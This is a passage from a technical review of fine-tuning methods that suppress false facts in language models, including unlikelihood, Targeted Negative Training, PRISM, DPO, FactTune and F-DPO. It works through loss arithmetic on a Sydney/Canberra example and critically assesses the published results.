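Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared the two penalties in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. Four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote about 112,000 summaries of news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked every span that the source did not support. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with cross-entropy on the clean summaries and a penalty on the marked spans. They weighted the penalty by ε, a number between 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy by 1 − ε.

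They also tried task-vector negation, which changes the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on some data and its weights before. The researchers computed one vector from faithful summaries (τ_pos) and one from unfaithful summaries (τ_neg), then combined them:

new weights = original weights + (1 − ε) τ_pos − ε τ_neg

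For Australia's capital, this would mean training a copy of the model to say Sydney and subtracting what it had learned.

GPT-4o scored each model for consistency with the source, and the table averages those scores over the three test sets. Higher is better, and the individual scores ranged from about 3.7 to 4.8.

| Model | SFT on clean summaries | Gradient ascent (ε = 0.01) | Unlikelihood (ε = 0.5) | Task-vector negation (ε = 0.3) |
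|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.02 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.95 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.15 | 4.17 | 4.34 | 4.25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.52 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.63 | 4.67 | 4.75 | 4.74 |

Unlikelihood improved on SFT by 0.12 to 0.19 for every model. Task-vector negation nearly matched unlikelihood on the two larger models but made the smallest one worse. Gradient ascent added only 0.02 to 0.04.

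The weights explain much of this. Gradient ascent helped only at ε = 0.01, and larger values eventually destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text. Task-vector negation tolerated moderate values. Unlikelihood still improved the summaries at 0.7, as one would expect from a penalty that shrinks as the false answer becomes less likely. Increasing its weight can still harm the model, though. When Li and colleagues used unlikelihood to discourage overused words, increasing the weight from 1 to 1,000 raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4.

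This is encouraging but indirect evidence that such penalties can correct stored facts. The facts in a summary are in the source text, so the models had to copy more carefully, not replace something they had memorised. GPT-4o also marked the errors and graded the results, so a model could score well by learning what GPT-4o tends to mark as an error. Scores from AlignScore, a separate automatic measure, mostly matched GPT-4o's grades. Scores from another measure, BARTScore, often did not. Huang, Yan and colleagues disregarded BARTScore because it gives higher scores to text with high token probabilities, which the penalties are meant to lower.

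### Targeted Negative Training

Neither penalty controls where the probability taken from the false answer goes. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) address this problem in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*. They look for the smallest change to the model's output that rules out the unwanted token, which is to set that token's probability to zero and scale up the others so that they sum to one. In the running example, removing Sydney gives a target of 0.75 for Canberra, 0.15 for Melbourne and 0.10 for the rest.

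Training then works as follows:

1. The original model writes answers, and someone (or some program) flags the bad tokens.
2. At each flagged token, the target q is the original model's distribution with that token removed and the rest rescaled.
3. At every other token, q is the original distribution unchanged.
4. Training reduces the distance between q and the new model's distribution p, with a weight w of α at flagged tokens and 1 elsewhere:

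L = Σ_t w_t D(q_t, p_t)

The distance D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose forward form is Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k). Some versions of the method use the reverse form, which swaps p and q, or replace D with plain cross-entropy at unflagged tokens.

The gradient of the forward version of Targeted Negative Training is p − q, which is 0.60 for Sydney, −0.45 for Canberra and −0.09 for Melbourne. Unlikelihood gives the same values, so the first step is identical. Later steps differ because unlikelihood recalculates its target from the changing model, while Targeted Negative Training keeps the original target. Canberra starts five times as likely as Melbourne. Under unlikelihood, this ratio grows to 7 after one step and 11 after three, because the most likely remaining token gains most. Targeted Negative Training pulls the ratio back towards 5. It also adds a term at unflagged tokens to protect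 the rest of the answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on T5, a 220-million-parameter model they had trained to summarise news. An automatic rule found unsupported content in 21% of its summaries. The table compares versions that cut this share by at least three-quarters. BLEU measures how closely the new summaries match the wording of the old ones. The last two columns count obvious glitches.

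| Training | Summaries with unsupported content (%) | BLEU | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.3 | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent and cross-entropy | 3.1 | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood and cross-entropy | 3.4 | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Targeted Negative Training (reverse, with cross-entropy) | 3.7 | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |

All three methods removed most of the unsupported content, but both ordinary penalties damaged fluency. The targeted method changed the summaries about as much as unlikelihood did, with far fewer glitches. Its advantage was larger in removing toxic language from replies to online comments, where the forward version kept a BLEU of 61 and produced 3 stray "??", while unlikelihood kept a BLEU of 37 and produced 1,122. On a one-billion-parameter PaLM 2 model, the targeted versions preserved the old summaries better only up to a 50% reduction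 in unsupported content.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to unlikelihood training. Welleck and colleagues paired the penalty with a correct target at the same position, whereas Zhang and colleagues had no corrected summaries and could apply cross-entropy only to the unpenalised tokens. Without any cross-entropy, the model produced only disfluent text after a few steps. A developer who knows that the answer is Canberra can supply the correct target that Zhang and colleagues lacked.

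Targeted Negative Training also doesn't supply the correct answer. If Melbourne is the model's second choice, removing Sydney gives a training target of 0.75 for Melbourne and 0.15 for Canberra. Zhang and colleagues warn that similar, unflagged errors may become more common. Their remedy is to flag those too, which can be done in any order because the calculation only deletes answers and rescales the rest. Removing both Sydney and Melbourne raises Canberra's target to 0.60. This is practical when a question has a few tempting wrong answers, but much less so for a birth date, where many wrong answers are plausible. Training also requires keeping the original model in memory and running it at every step, though the finished model takes no more compute to run.

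### Tokens that true and false sentences share

All these penalties act on tokens, and a false statement consists mostly of tokens that also appear in true ones. Li and colleagues penalised every token of a contradictory reply. Suppose that a developer does the same with "The capital of Australia is Sydney" while training on "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The first five words are the same in both sentences. At each of them, cross-entropy and the penalty pull in opposite directions:

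−log p − α log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, training pulls the probability of each opening word towards 0.5. At that level, the model would write all five in a row only about 3% of the time, so it has learned to avoid even the true version of the sentence.

The same thing can happen inside a name. Suppose a model answers "New Zealand" when asked which territory has Nouméa as its capital, and "New" is a separate token. The correct answer is New Caledonia, so a penalty on both words of the wrong name also discourages the first word of the right one. Zhang and colleagues note that a token should be flagged only if no acceptable text can follow it, but for simplicity they flagged every token of an unwanted phrase. GPT-4o's labels in the summarisation study have a similar problem. An example in its instructions marks all of "the jet made an evasive maneuver", although the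 error begins only after "the jet". For a single known error, this is easy to fix by comparing the false answer with the true one and starting the penalty at the first token where they differ.

That does not protect true sentences in which Sydney is the right answer. Suppose that for "The largest city in Australia is" the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.90 and Melbourne 0.10, and that this context has a similarity of 0.9 to the question about the capital. If training changes only the output vectors, as in the earlier example, one SFT step on the capital lowers Sydney's probability here to about 0.85. Adding the penalty with α = 1 doubles the push against Sydney and lowers its probability to about 0.75. A developer who penalises a name should therefore also train on some questions to which that name is the correct answer.

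## Penalising confidence in doubtful training tokens

To penalise a model for naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, someone has to know that the answer is wrong. Usually nobody has checked every statement in a set of several hundred thousand training answers, and if one of them contains this error, SFT reinforces it. A developer can delete doubtful statements, mask the loss on them, or keep them and stop the model from becoming too sure of them. All three options require finding those statements first.

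### Finding false statements in training answers

The model's own loss is the signal that takes the least computation to obtain. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) drops the training examples with the highest loss, on the theory that false or unsupported text is harder to predict. Training uses every example at first, because early losses are uninformative. The program then estimates a loss cutoff for the worst fraction of examples, updates it every 10,000 examples, and ignores any example whose loss is above the cutoff.

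Some evidence supports the theory. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) reports that on a noisy set of news summaries, models gave correct information high probability early in training and learned hallucinated tokens with less confidence. But loss isn't reliable enough to sort individual examples. In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024), examples with unsupported content did not always have a higher loss than clean ones, and many summaries still contained hallucinations after truncation.

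When a model has memorised an error, the false target has a lower loss than the true one. If the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.98 as Australia's capital and Canberra 0.01, Sydney has a loss of 0.02 and Canberra a loss of 4.6. Truncation would therefore drop the correction and keep the error.

Checking claims against outside evidence avoids this problem. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. The procedure splits a text into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and checks them against a chosen source instead of judging whether they are true in general. Human annotators applied it to biographies of 183 people written by three commercial systems of the time.

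In their results, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. For example, one biography gave 25 November 2023 as the date the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, but Wikipedia has November 2020. The person and the event are right, so labelling the whole sentence as doubtful also casts doubt on them. *BALTO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method that checks claims against a supplied document, penalises only the smallest set of wrong tokens in each false claim.

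The labels are also imperfect. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system. When Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found three annotation errors and one case where Wikipedia contradicted itself.

### How PRISM turns doubt into a penalty

In April 2026, researchers at Tencent proposed PRISM, a form of SFT that penalises confidence in risky tokens. These are tokens in a training answer that belong to a poorly supported factual claim. The researchers argue that ordinary SFT makes a model overconfident in such claims because it always pushes the target token's probability towards 1.

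*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five model families on factual questions. The tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, meaning errors to which they gave a probability of 0.95 or more. But instruction-tuned models have often been through preference training as well, so this comparison can't show how much of the increase comes from supervised fine-tuning.

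PRISM prepares its training data as follows:

1. It splits each answer into atomic facts and marks the span of words that states each one.
2. It checks the facts and labels each sentence with a level of risk.
3. It records which sentences depend on which others and passes risk along these links.
4. It gives the tokens in each factual span a support weight w, which is 1 for a fully supported claim and lower for a doubtful one.

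The third step deals with errors that lead to further errors. If an answer names Sydney as the capital and then describes the parliament building there, the second claim depends on the first, which is wrong. Min and colleagues found a similar pattern in model-written biographies, where later facts were less accurate, and they name errors carried forward from earlier text as one likely cause.

The researchers applied this to a cleaned collection of real conversations between users and language models. It produced 265,568 training examples with about 3.3 million atomic facts, or 12 per example, and 867,000 links. About 324,000 of the links show that the user's message supports a fact, which matters when someone pastes in an article and asks about it. At this scale, a 5% labelling error rate would leave about 165,000 facts mislabelled.

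During training, PRISM adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss. With p_t for the probability of the training token at position t, the total loss is

L = −(1/N_sft) Σ_t log p_t − (λα/N_fact) Σ_{t in F} g_t log(1 − p_t)

The first sum is ordinary SFT over N_sft tokens. The second, the complement loss, is an unlikelihood loss on the N_fact tokens in factual spans (the set F), so it acts on words that the first sum is trying to teach. The constants λ and α set its strength. The switch g_t is 1 when two gates are both open and 0 otherwise. One gate opens only if the model already leans towards the risky token. The other is a margin test, which compares the training token with its most likely rival:

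α × w × p(training token) ≥ p(best rival)

*Forgetting* (2025) also lowers the probability of some training tokens while teaching the rest, but it selects tokens that seem misleading in general rather than tokens that state doubtful facts. It uses gradient ascent, whereas PRISM uses the gentler unlikelihood loss and applies it only to tokens that the model favours.

### Which tokens pass the margin test

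Suppose a training token has a probability of 0.8, its most likely rival has 0.1, and α is 0.3. The test passes only if 0.3 × w × 0.8 is at least 0.1, so the support weight w must be at least 0.1/(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.42. PRISM would penalise a claim with a support weight of 0.6 but not a more doubtful claim with a weight of 0.2, and it would never penalise a claim with no support.

This is the reverse of what the researchers say they intend, which is to penalise confidence in weakly supported claims. Using 1 − w in place of w would restore the intended order, and anyone who implements the method should check which of the two the code uses. (The researchers do not report this threshold or the balance point derived below. Both are arithmetic from their formulas.)

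The test also allows the probability of a false answer to rise before anything counteracts the increase. The table shows the running example with Sydney as the training answer and a step size of 1.

| Cross-entropy steps on "Sydney" | Sydney | Canberra | Lowest w that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | None |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

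At the start, even a weight of 1 wouldn't trigger the penalty. A claim with a weight of 0.4 triggers it only after three steps of ordinary SFT have raised Sydney's probability from 0.60 to 0.85. A memorised error triggers it at once, because with Sydney at 0.98 and Canberra at 0.01, a weight of 0.03 is enough. PRISM therefore penalises the confident falsehoods that loss truncation misses, but not the hesitant ones that truncation would drop.

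Since w is at most 1, the test passes only while the risky token is at least 3.3 times as likely as the most likely alternative, so the penalty switches off well before the two become equally likely. Unless a single update is too large or changes to the shared weights have side effects, the penalty can lower the model's confidence in Sydney but can't make Canberra the most likely answer.

### Where the penalty balances cross-entropy

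At a risky token, cross-entropy pushes the probability up and the penalty pushes it down. For a single token the two terms are

−(1/N_sft) log p − (λα/N_fact) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p)/p = λα × N_sft/N_fact, so the two forces balance at

p = 1/(1 + λ × α × N_sft/N_fact)

With λ = 0.1, α = 0.3 and one factual token in every five, cross-entropy and the penalty balance at a probability of 1/1.15, or about 0.87. Below that level, cross-entropy is stronger. At a probability of 0.8, it raises the token's logit by 0.20 for every 0.12 that the penalty takes off, so training still reinforces the doubtful claim, but more slowly. At 0.98, the penalty is far stronger, at 0.15 against 0.02. PRISM in this form therefore limits how confident the model becomes in a false statement but doesn't stop the model from learning it.

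The limit is loosest for the most doubtful claims because of the margin test. Suppose the best rival has half the remaining probability. A claim with w = 0.1 passes the test only when its own probability is above 0.94, so cross-entropy can raise it to that level unopposed. A claim with w = 0.5 would settle at 0.87. Real training may not reach either level, since the researchers made only one pass over the data.

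The balance at 0.87 depends on SFT training on risky tokens, and the researchers' descriptions conflict on whether it does. They define the cross-entropy loss as covering all valid tokens. But in their ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, they describe the full method as including a "knowledge mask". They define that mask elsewhere as excluding every factual span with a score below 1 from the cross-entropy loss.

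If the mask applies, nothing pushes the doubtful token's probability up. A token with probability 0.8, w = 0.5 and half of the remaining probability on its rival would fall to about 0.77, where the margin test fails and the penalty stops. A token with w = 0.2 would receive no direct training in either direction. The false statement would then gain little, but nearly all of the protection would come from the mask. Unlike the penalty, the mask also prevents the model from learning a true fact from an example if the checker wrongly marks that fact as doubtful.

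*Do I Really Know?* (2026) also uses this kind of masking, but without a penalty. It trains models on records in which the model answers a question and then verifies its answer. One version of the training computes the loss on every stage except those that contain a false answer, so that the model can learn from the verification without learning the falsehood.

### Results on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1

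The researchers trained three base models with ordinary SFT, PRISM, SEAL (which adds a token for rejecting the target) and NOVA (which keeps only familiar, high-quality examples). The factual average covers HHEM, an automatic judge of whether a text agrees with its source, and PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. The general average covers MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), school maths, programming and following instructions.

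| Model | Average | SFT | SEAL | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Factual | 74.01 | 72.96 | 74.35 | 74.49 |
| | General | 75.35 | 76.09 | 74.11 | 77.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual | 72.98 | 75.04 | 74.89 | 75.73 |
| | General | 73.86 | 77.19 | 77.78 | 77.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 71.47 | 71.42 | 67.15 | 72.91 |
| | General | 47.31 | 46.99 | 49.14 | 47.97 |

PRISM has the highest factual average on all three models, beating the next best method by 0.14, 0.69 and 1.44 points. This consistency is some evidence in its favour, since SEAL and NOVA each did worse than SFT on at least one model. However, SEAL was at a disadvantage because the researchers used its reject token when generating answers but not the search through candidates that had produced much of its gain in earlier tests.

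The largest improvement over SFT, 2.75 points on Qwen3-8B, is probably partly due to a weak baseline. With SFT, the 8B model scored lower than the 4B model on PopQA (54.9 against 58.5) and far lower on instruction following (45.7 against 60.8). With each of the other three methods, the 8B model scored between 58 and 61 on PopQA and 61 or 62 on instruction following. Since these three methods are quite different but produced similar scores, it is more likely that the SFT run went badly than that each method fixed the same problem.

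The researchers say Qwen3-4B gained little because its HHEM score was already about 95, which left little room to improve. But the larger model's HHEM score was just as high, and its gain came mostly from PopQA, where both models had plenty of room.

The tables give one score per setting, with no repeated runs or margins of error. The variants tested on Qwen3-4B give some idea of how much scores move for other reasons:

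| Training on Qwen3-4B | Factual average | General average | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (λ = 0) | 74.01 | 75.35 | 60.81 |
| PRISM, λ = 0.01 | 73.65 | 74.23 | 53.42 |
| PRISM, λ = 0.1 | 74.49 | 77.06 | 63.40 |
| PRISM, λ = 0.5 | 73.81 | 73.33 | 51.76 |
| PRISM, λ = 1.0 | 74.10 | 73.85 | 54.53 |
| Mask without the penalty | 73.84 | 74.99 | 61.74 |
| Penalty without the mask | 74.33 | 72.97 | 52.31 |

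The figures don't show the trade-off the researchers describe, in which a stronger penalty improves facts and harms general ability. As λ increases, the factual average falls, rises, falls and rises again, and at two of the four settings it is below that of plain SFT. At λ = 0.01 the penalty is almost zero, yet the score for following instructions is at least seven points lower than with no penalty, with or without the mask. A penalty ten times stronger gives the best score of all. Chance differences between training runs explain this more easily than the loss does, and they could also explain a factual gain of half a point.

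The same caution applies to the ablation. The researchers conclude that the mask and the penalty complement each other because the full method has the best averages. On facts, the penalty alone scores within 0.16 points of the full method, and the mask alone does slightly worse than SFT, so the case for combining them rests mainly on the general average. Most of the full method's lead over the penalty alone on that average comes from the erratic instruction score, and about half of its smaller lead over the mask alone comes from the programming test.

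### Whether the tests measure memorised facts

PopQA and TriviaQA usually test a model's memory, but PRISM's evaluation included retrieved documents with each question, so a model could find the answer in the text, whatever training had done to its stored facts. HHEM likewise compares an output with a source. None of the three can show whether PRISM stopped a model from learning a false claim or weakened an error the model already had.

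Answering from memory is much harder. In *Stick to What You Know*, the same Qwen3 4B base model wrote biographies without documents after ordinary SFT, and only 36% of its claims were supported.

Of the benchmarks in PRISM's results, MMLU comes closest to testing memory, because it supplies no documents. PRISM scored 0.7 points higher than SFT on Qwen3-4B, but 0.7 lower on Qwen3-8B and 3.0 lower on Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU mixes knowledge with reasoning, and these are single runs too, so the results are weak evidence that PRISM harms stored knowledge, but they show no sign of a benefit.

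PRISM's gains could still be useful in a system that always retrieves documents. A model that is less confident in its own doubtful facts may rely more on the documents it is given, although the experiments don't test that explanation. To test PRISM on memorised errors, a researcher could plant known falsehoods in the training answers, train one model with the penalty and one without, and ask both about the falsehoods without supplying documents.

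### Giving checked facts more weight

PRISM reduces training on doubtful spans, whereas Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, increase it on important spans. They trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 questions, each with a verified answer and supporting text from Wikipedia. The model learned three tasks: answering the question directly, writing the supporting fact given only the question, and answering given both the question and the fact.

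When the model writes the fact, the loss on two kinds of tokens counts 1.1 times as much as the loss on the rest. The first kind is the names of people, places and the like, which earlier research found models often get wrong. The second is the 30 tokens that matter most in the model's own pattern of attention. In the running example, a weight of 1.1 would increase the push on Canberra's logit only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.77.

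The tests supplied no documents. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and FACTOR requires the model to pick the true continuation of a passage.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | After Faithful Finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: best true answer ranked first (%) | 24.60 | 24.48 |
| TruthfulQA: probability given to true answers (%) | 37.76 | 38.62 |
| FACTOR, news (%) | 72.20 | 74.90 |
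| FACTOR, Wikipedia (%) | 58.65 | 61.06 |

The method improved FACTOR scores by about 2.5 points but had almost no effect on popular misconceptions, which more closely resemble memorised errors. The comparison is with the model before the extra training, so the gains also include the effects of that training and the extra tasks.

The only ablation that isolates the effect of extra weight on names also uses TruthX, a separate method that edits the model's internal states. The extra weight raised the share of questions where the model ranked the best true answer first from 51.8% to 52.3%, and the probability assigned to true answers from 73.2% to 73.3%. Hu and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest test score in each case and used only one random seed, so differences this small mean very little.

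The two approaches are compatible because they apply to different text. A developer could give checked corrections more weight and mask unverified claims in the same dataset. Weighting names without checking them first is dangerous, because any false names would also get more weight.

### Repeating true facts and making the model overconfident

PRISM treats confidence as the problem, but more confidence can sometimes reduce false statements. The argument starts from a result by Kalai and Vempala about calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things are true, as when it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance. For facts that follow no pattern, they proved that

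hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − two small terms

The monofact rate is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, and miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. If 28% of the facts appear once and miscalibration is 0.10, the theorem implies that at least about 18% of what the model generates will be false. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum would be 28%. Worse calibration therefore allows fewer hallucinations but doesn't guarantee them.

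Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether a developer can exploit this. They wrote 10,000 invented biographies with seven attributes each and varied how often each biography appeared in the training data. They then fine-tuned small models and measured false statements in freely generated text and wrong completions of prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". To miscalibrate a model deliberately, they repeated a small random share of the training examples.

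False statements in T5-Small's free text fell by roughly 40% when 5% of the examples were repeated ten times in the last third of training, at a monofact rate of about 28%. Miscalibration rose, as intended. Accuracy on the prompts stayed about the same once the repetition began, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. Miao and Kearns suggest that the repeated facts take probability away from uncertain statements, which include most of the false ones.

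The result depends heavily on the type of model. T5 reads its input with one network and writes with another, while GPT-2, Qwen3 and Llama each use a single network that continues text. In two sizes of GPT-2, repetition late in training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition at both the start and the end had no effect in any model. For the kind of model that developers now fine-tune, the reduction is therefore closer to 10% than 40%, and this figure comes from tests of old models on facts about invented people.

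This is consistent with the reasoning behind PRISM. The theorem assumes that every training statement is true, so the added confidence in these experiments goes to true facts. In a dataset with false answers, repeating a random 5% would strengthen some of the errors. But the experiments do show that lower confidence isn't a goal in itself. A penalty that lowered the model's confidence in every factual token to 0.87, true or false, would weaken its confidence in true facts without helping it distinguish them from false ones.

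Repetition is also a poor way to correct a specific answer. The 40% reduction applies to what the model writes when the prompt doesn't call for a particular fact, and a model can improve that figure by keeping to a few well-learned statements. Miao and Kearns warn that the model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. A developer who repeats the correction about Canberra many times should therefore check whether Canberra appears in answers about other capitals.

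## Training the model to prefer the true answer to the false one

A developer who knows the true answer and the model's usual false one can pair them for preference training, marking "Canberra" as better than "Sydney", for example. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO trains the model directly on the pairs, without first training a separate model to score answers as the older method does.

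### The DPO loss

DPO compares the model with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from just before this stage of training. With p for the model's probability of a whole answer and p_ref for the reference model's, the margin is

m = log[p(true) / p_ref(true)] − log[p(false) / p_ref(false)]

and the loss is

L = −log σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The first term of m measures how much more likely the true answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the false answer. Each pair's gradient is scaled by β × σ(−βm), so it shrinks as m grows. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model before the gradient fades.

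At the start of training, m is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for every pair. The loss measures only the change since then, so it doesn't show which answer is more probable. In the running example, where Sydney starts at 0.60 and Canberra at 0.30, the two become equally probable when the loss falls to 0.66 (with β = 0.1). If Sydney had started at 0.98 and Canberra at 0.01, the loss would have to fall to 0.49.

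The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the pair "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the first five words contribute equally to both answers, so they cancel out of the margin. DPO therefore avoids the conflict created by training on the true sentence while penalising every word of the false one. Words after the city names don't cancel, because they follow different text. If the false answer continues "Sydney, on the south-east coast", DPO also makes that correct description of Sydney less likely.

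### When the true answer loses probability too

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. The table compares two possible updates to the running example, with log-probabilities in brackets.

| | Start | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 (−1.20) | 0.66 (−0.42) | 0.15 (−1.90) |
| Sydney | 0.60 (−0.51) | 0.22 (−1.51) | 0.05 (−3.00) |
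| All other answers | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Margin m | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Cross-entropy on Canberra | 1.20 | 0.42 | 1.90 |

DPO scores the two updates equally because both leave Canberra three times as likely as Sydney. But update A corrects the error, while update B halves the probability of the right answer and may leave the model answering Melbourne. The part of the loss that lowers the false answer's probability works like gradient ascent. Canberra's log-probability can rise by at most 1.20, whereas Sydney's can fall without limit, so a large margin on a short answer has to come mostly from making the false answer less likely.

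If training changed the logits directly, Update B could not happen, because at a single position DPO would raise Canberra's logit and lower Sydney's by the same amount, which could only raise Canberra's probability. But real training also moves the hidden vector, in the direction of Canberra's output vector minus Sydney's. Suppose those output vectors have lengths 1 and 2 and a dot product of 1.2. Adding their difference to the hidden vector changes Canberra's logit by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and Sydney's by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. The gap between the logits widens, which lowers the loss, but both logits fall. If the same movement raises a third city's logit, Canberra can lose probability.

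This may do little harm in general chat, where many answers are acceptable, but a factual correction has to move probability to one particular answer. Adding cross-entropy on the true answer is a simple precaution. In the table, the sum of the two losses falls from 1.90 to 1.03 under update A but rises to 2.50 under update B. Developers should also track the true answer's own probability during training, because the DPO loss can fall even when that probability falls.

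### FactTune

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, applied DPO to facts without human labels. Their method, FactTune, builds its pairs as follows:

1. The model writes ten short biographies of each person, or six answers to each medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims.
3. A program scores each claim for truthfulness and averages the scores over the answer.
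4. For every two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher average becomes the preferred answer.

One version uses a small model to check each claim against Wikipedia, and the answer's score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The other version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times, and the score is the share of those answers in the largest matching group.

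The second version rewards consistency, so it can't detect memorised errors. It also doesn't check whether a claim matches the largest group of answers. If the model answers Sydney 20 times out of 20, claims naming Sydney and Canberra both get a perfect score, provided that GPT-3.5 turns them into the same question.

The training set covered 296 people and 150 medical conditions, and the test set covered others. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B. Llama-2-chat is Meta's chat version, which had already been trained on human preferences.

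| Model | Biographies: correct / wrong | Error rate (%) | Medical: correct / wrong | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 25.2 | 9.6 / 5.5 | 36.4 |
| Base model after SFT | 12.2 / 5.2 | 29.9 | 11.8 / 6.8 | 36.5 |
| FactTune with Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 10.5 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 21.7 |
| FactTune without a reference | 11.3 / 2.1 | 15.4 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 29.6 |
| Llama-2-chat, then FactTune with Wikipedia | 19.9 / 4.1 | 16.9 | 9.4 / 5.3 | 31.8 |

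FactTune with Wikipedia had an error rate 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. Tian and colleagues emphasise these figures, but the comparison is between a model trained for one narrow task and a general assistant. When the researchers applied FactTune to Llama-2-chat itself, the error rate fell by 33% on biographies and 13% on medical questions. Paid human checkers, working on the Llama 1 version, found that the share of correct facts in biographies rose from 58% to 85%, so the gains were not just a product of the automatic scoring.

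FactTune can train the model to prefer a true answer only if the model has produced that answer. If Canberra has a probability of 0.30, ten samples will almost certainly include it. If it has a probability of 0.01, they have only about a one-in-ten chance of including it. Sampling will therefore often yield no useful pair for a memorised error, and someone will have to write the true answer.

### Smaller gains in later tests

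Other researchers have since used FactTune as a baseline. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, found that it cut the error rate in biographies by 13% on the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 15% on that of Llama 3 8B. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found that it cut errors by 11% on Llama 3.1 8B. Both teams were promoting rival methods and had little reason to make FactTune perform as well as it could, and Xie and Zhou's team used the chat models themselves as fact-checkers. Even so, these figures are much closer to the results for Llama-2-chat than to the headline 58%.

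Amatya, Setty and colleagues reported more discouraging results in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), a reproduction of five methods that did not include FactTune. Two of the five, FLAME and FactAlign, train on stored preference data. FLAME uses DPO in its second stage, while FactAlign labels individual answers and sentences as desirable or undesirable instead of pairing them. The researchers applied both to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and checked the models' claims against web searches. In biographies, 35.1% of claims had support before training, compared with 33.8% after FLAME and 34.3% after FactAlign. On a broader set of requests, the figures were 61.8%, 62.1% and 59.8%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

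Amatya and colleagues ran each method once, training only small sets of added weights, often for less time than the original researchers. Their base model had already been through preference training, which may leave less to gain. When they rebuilt FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters, its factual score was higher than the published one, although the model followed instructions less well. The choice of evidence affected scores more than any training method. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points. A developer should therefore be wary of a gain of a few points measured by a single checker.

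### Preference data that favours false answers

Most preference data comes from people or models choosing the answer they like better, and they may like a confident falsehood. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of an annotator who prefers an elaborate answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the correct one-word answer, "Canberra". Training on that preference with DPO would reinforce the error. In their tests of seven models, ordinary DPO on general preference data made five of the models give a larger share of answers with noticeable errors.

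Their method, F-DPO, labels each answer as factual or not and swaps any pair in which the preferred answer is false and the rejected one true. It also adds pairs in which a language model has inserted plausible errors into a correct answer. For pairs that set a true answer against a false one, the loss becomes

L = −log σ(β(m − λ)), with λ = 100

The large λ keeps the push strong for much longer. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 50, the push in ordinary DPO has fallen to about 1% of its initial strength, while in F-DPO it is still close to its maximum. On a short answer, nearly all of that margin has to come from making the false answer less likely, so F-DPO seems especially prone to the problem in update B.

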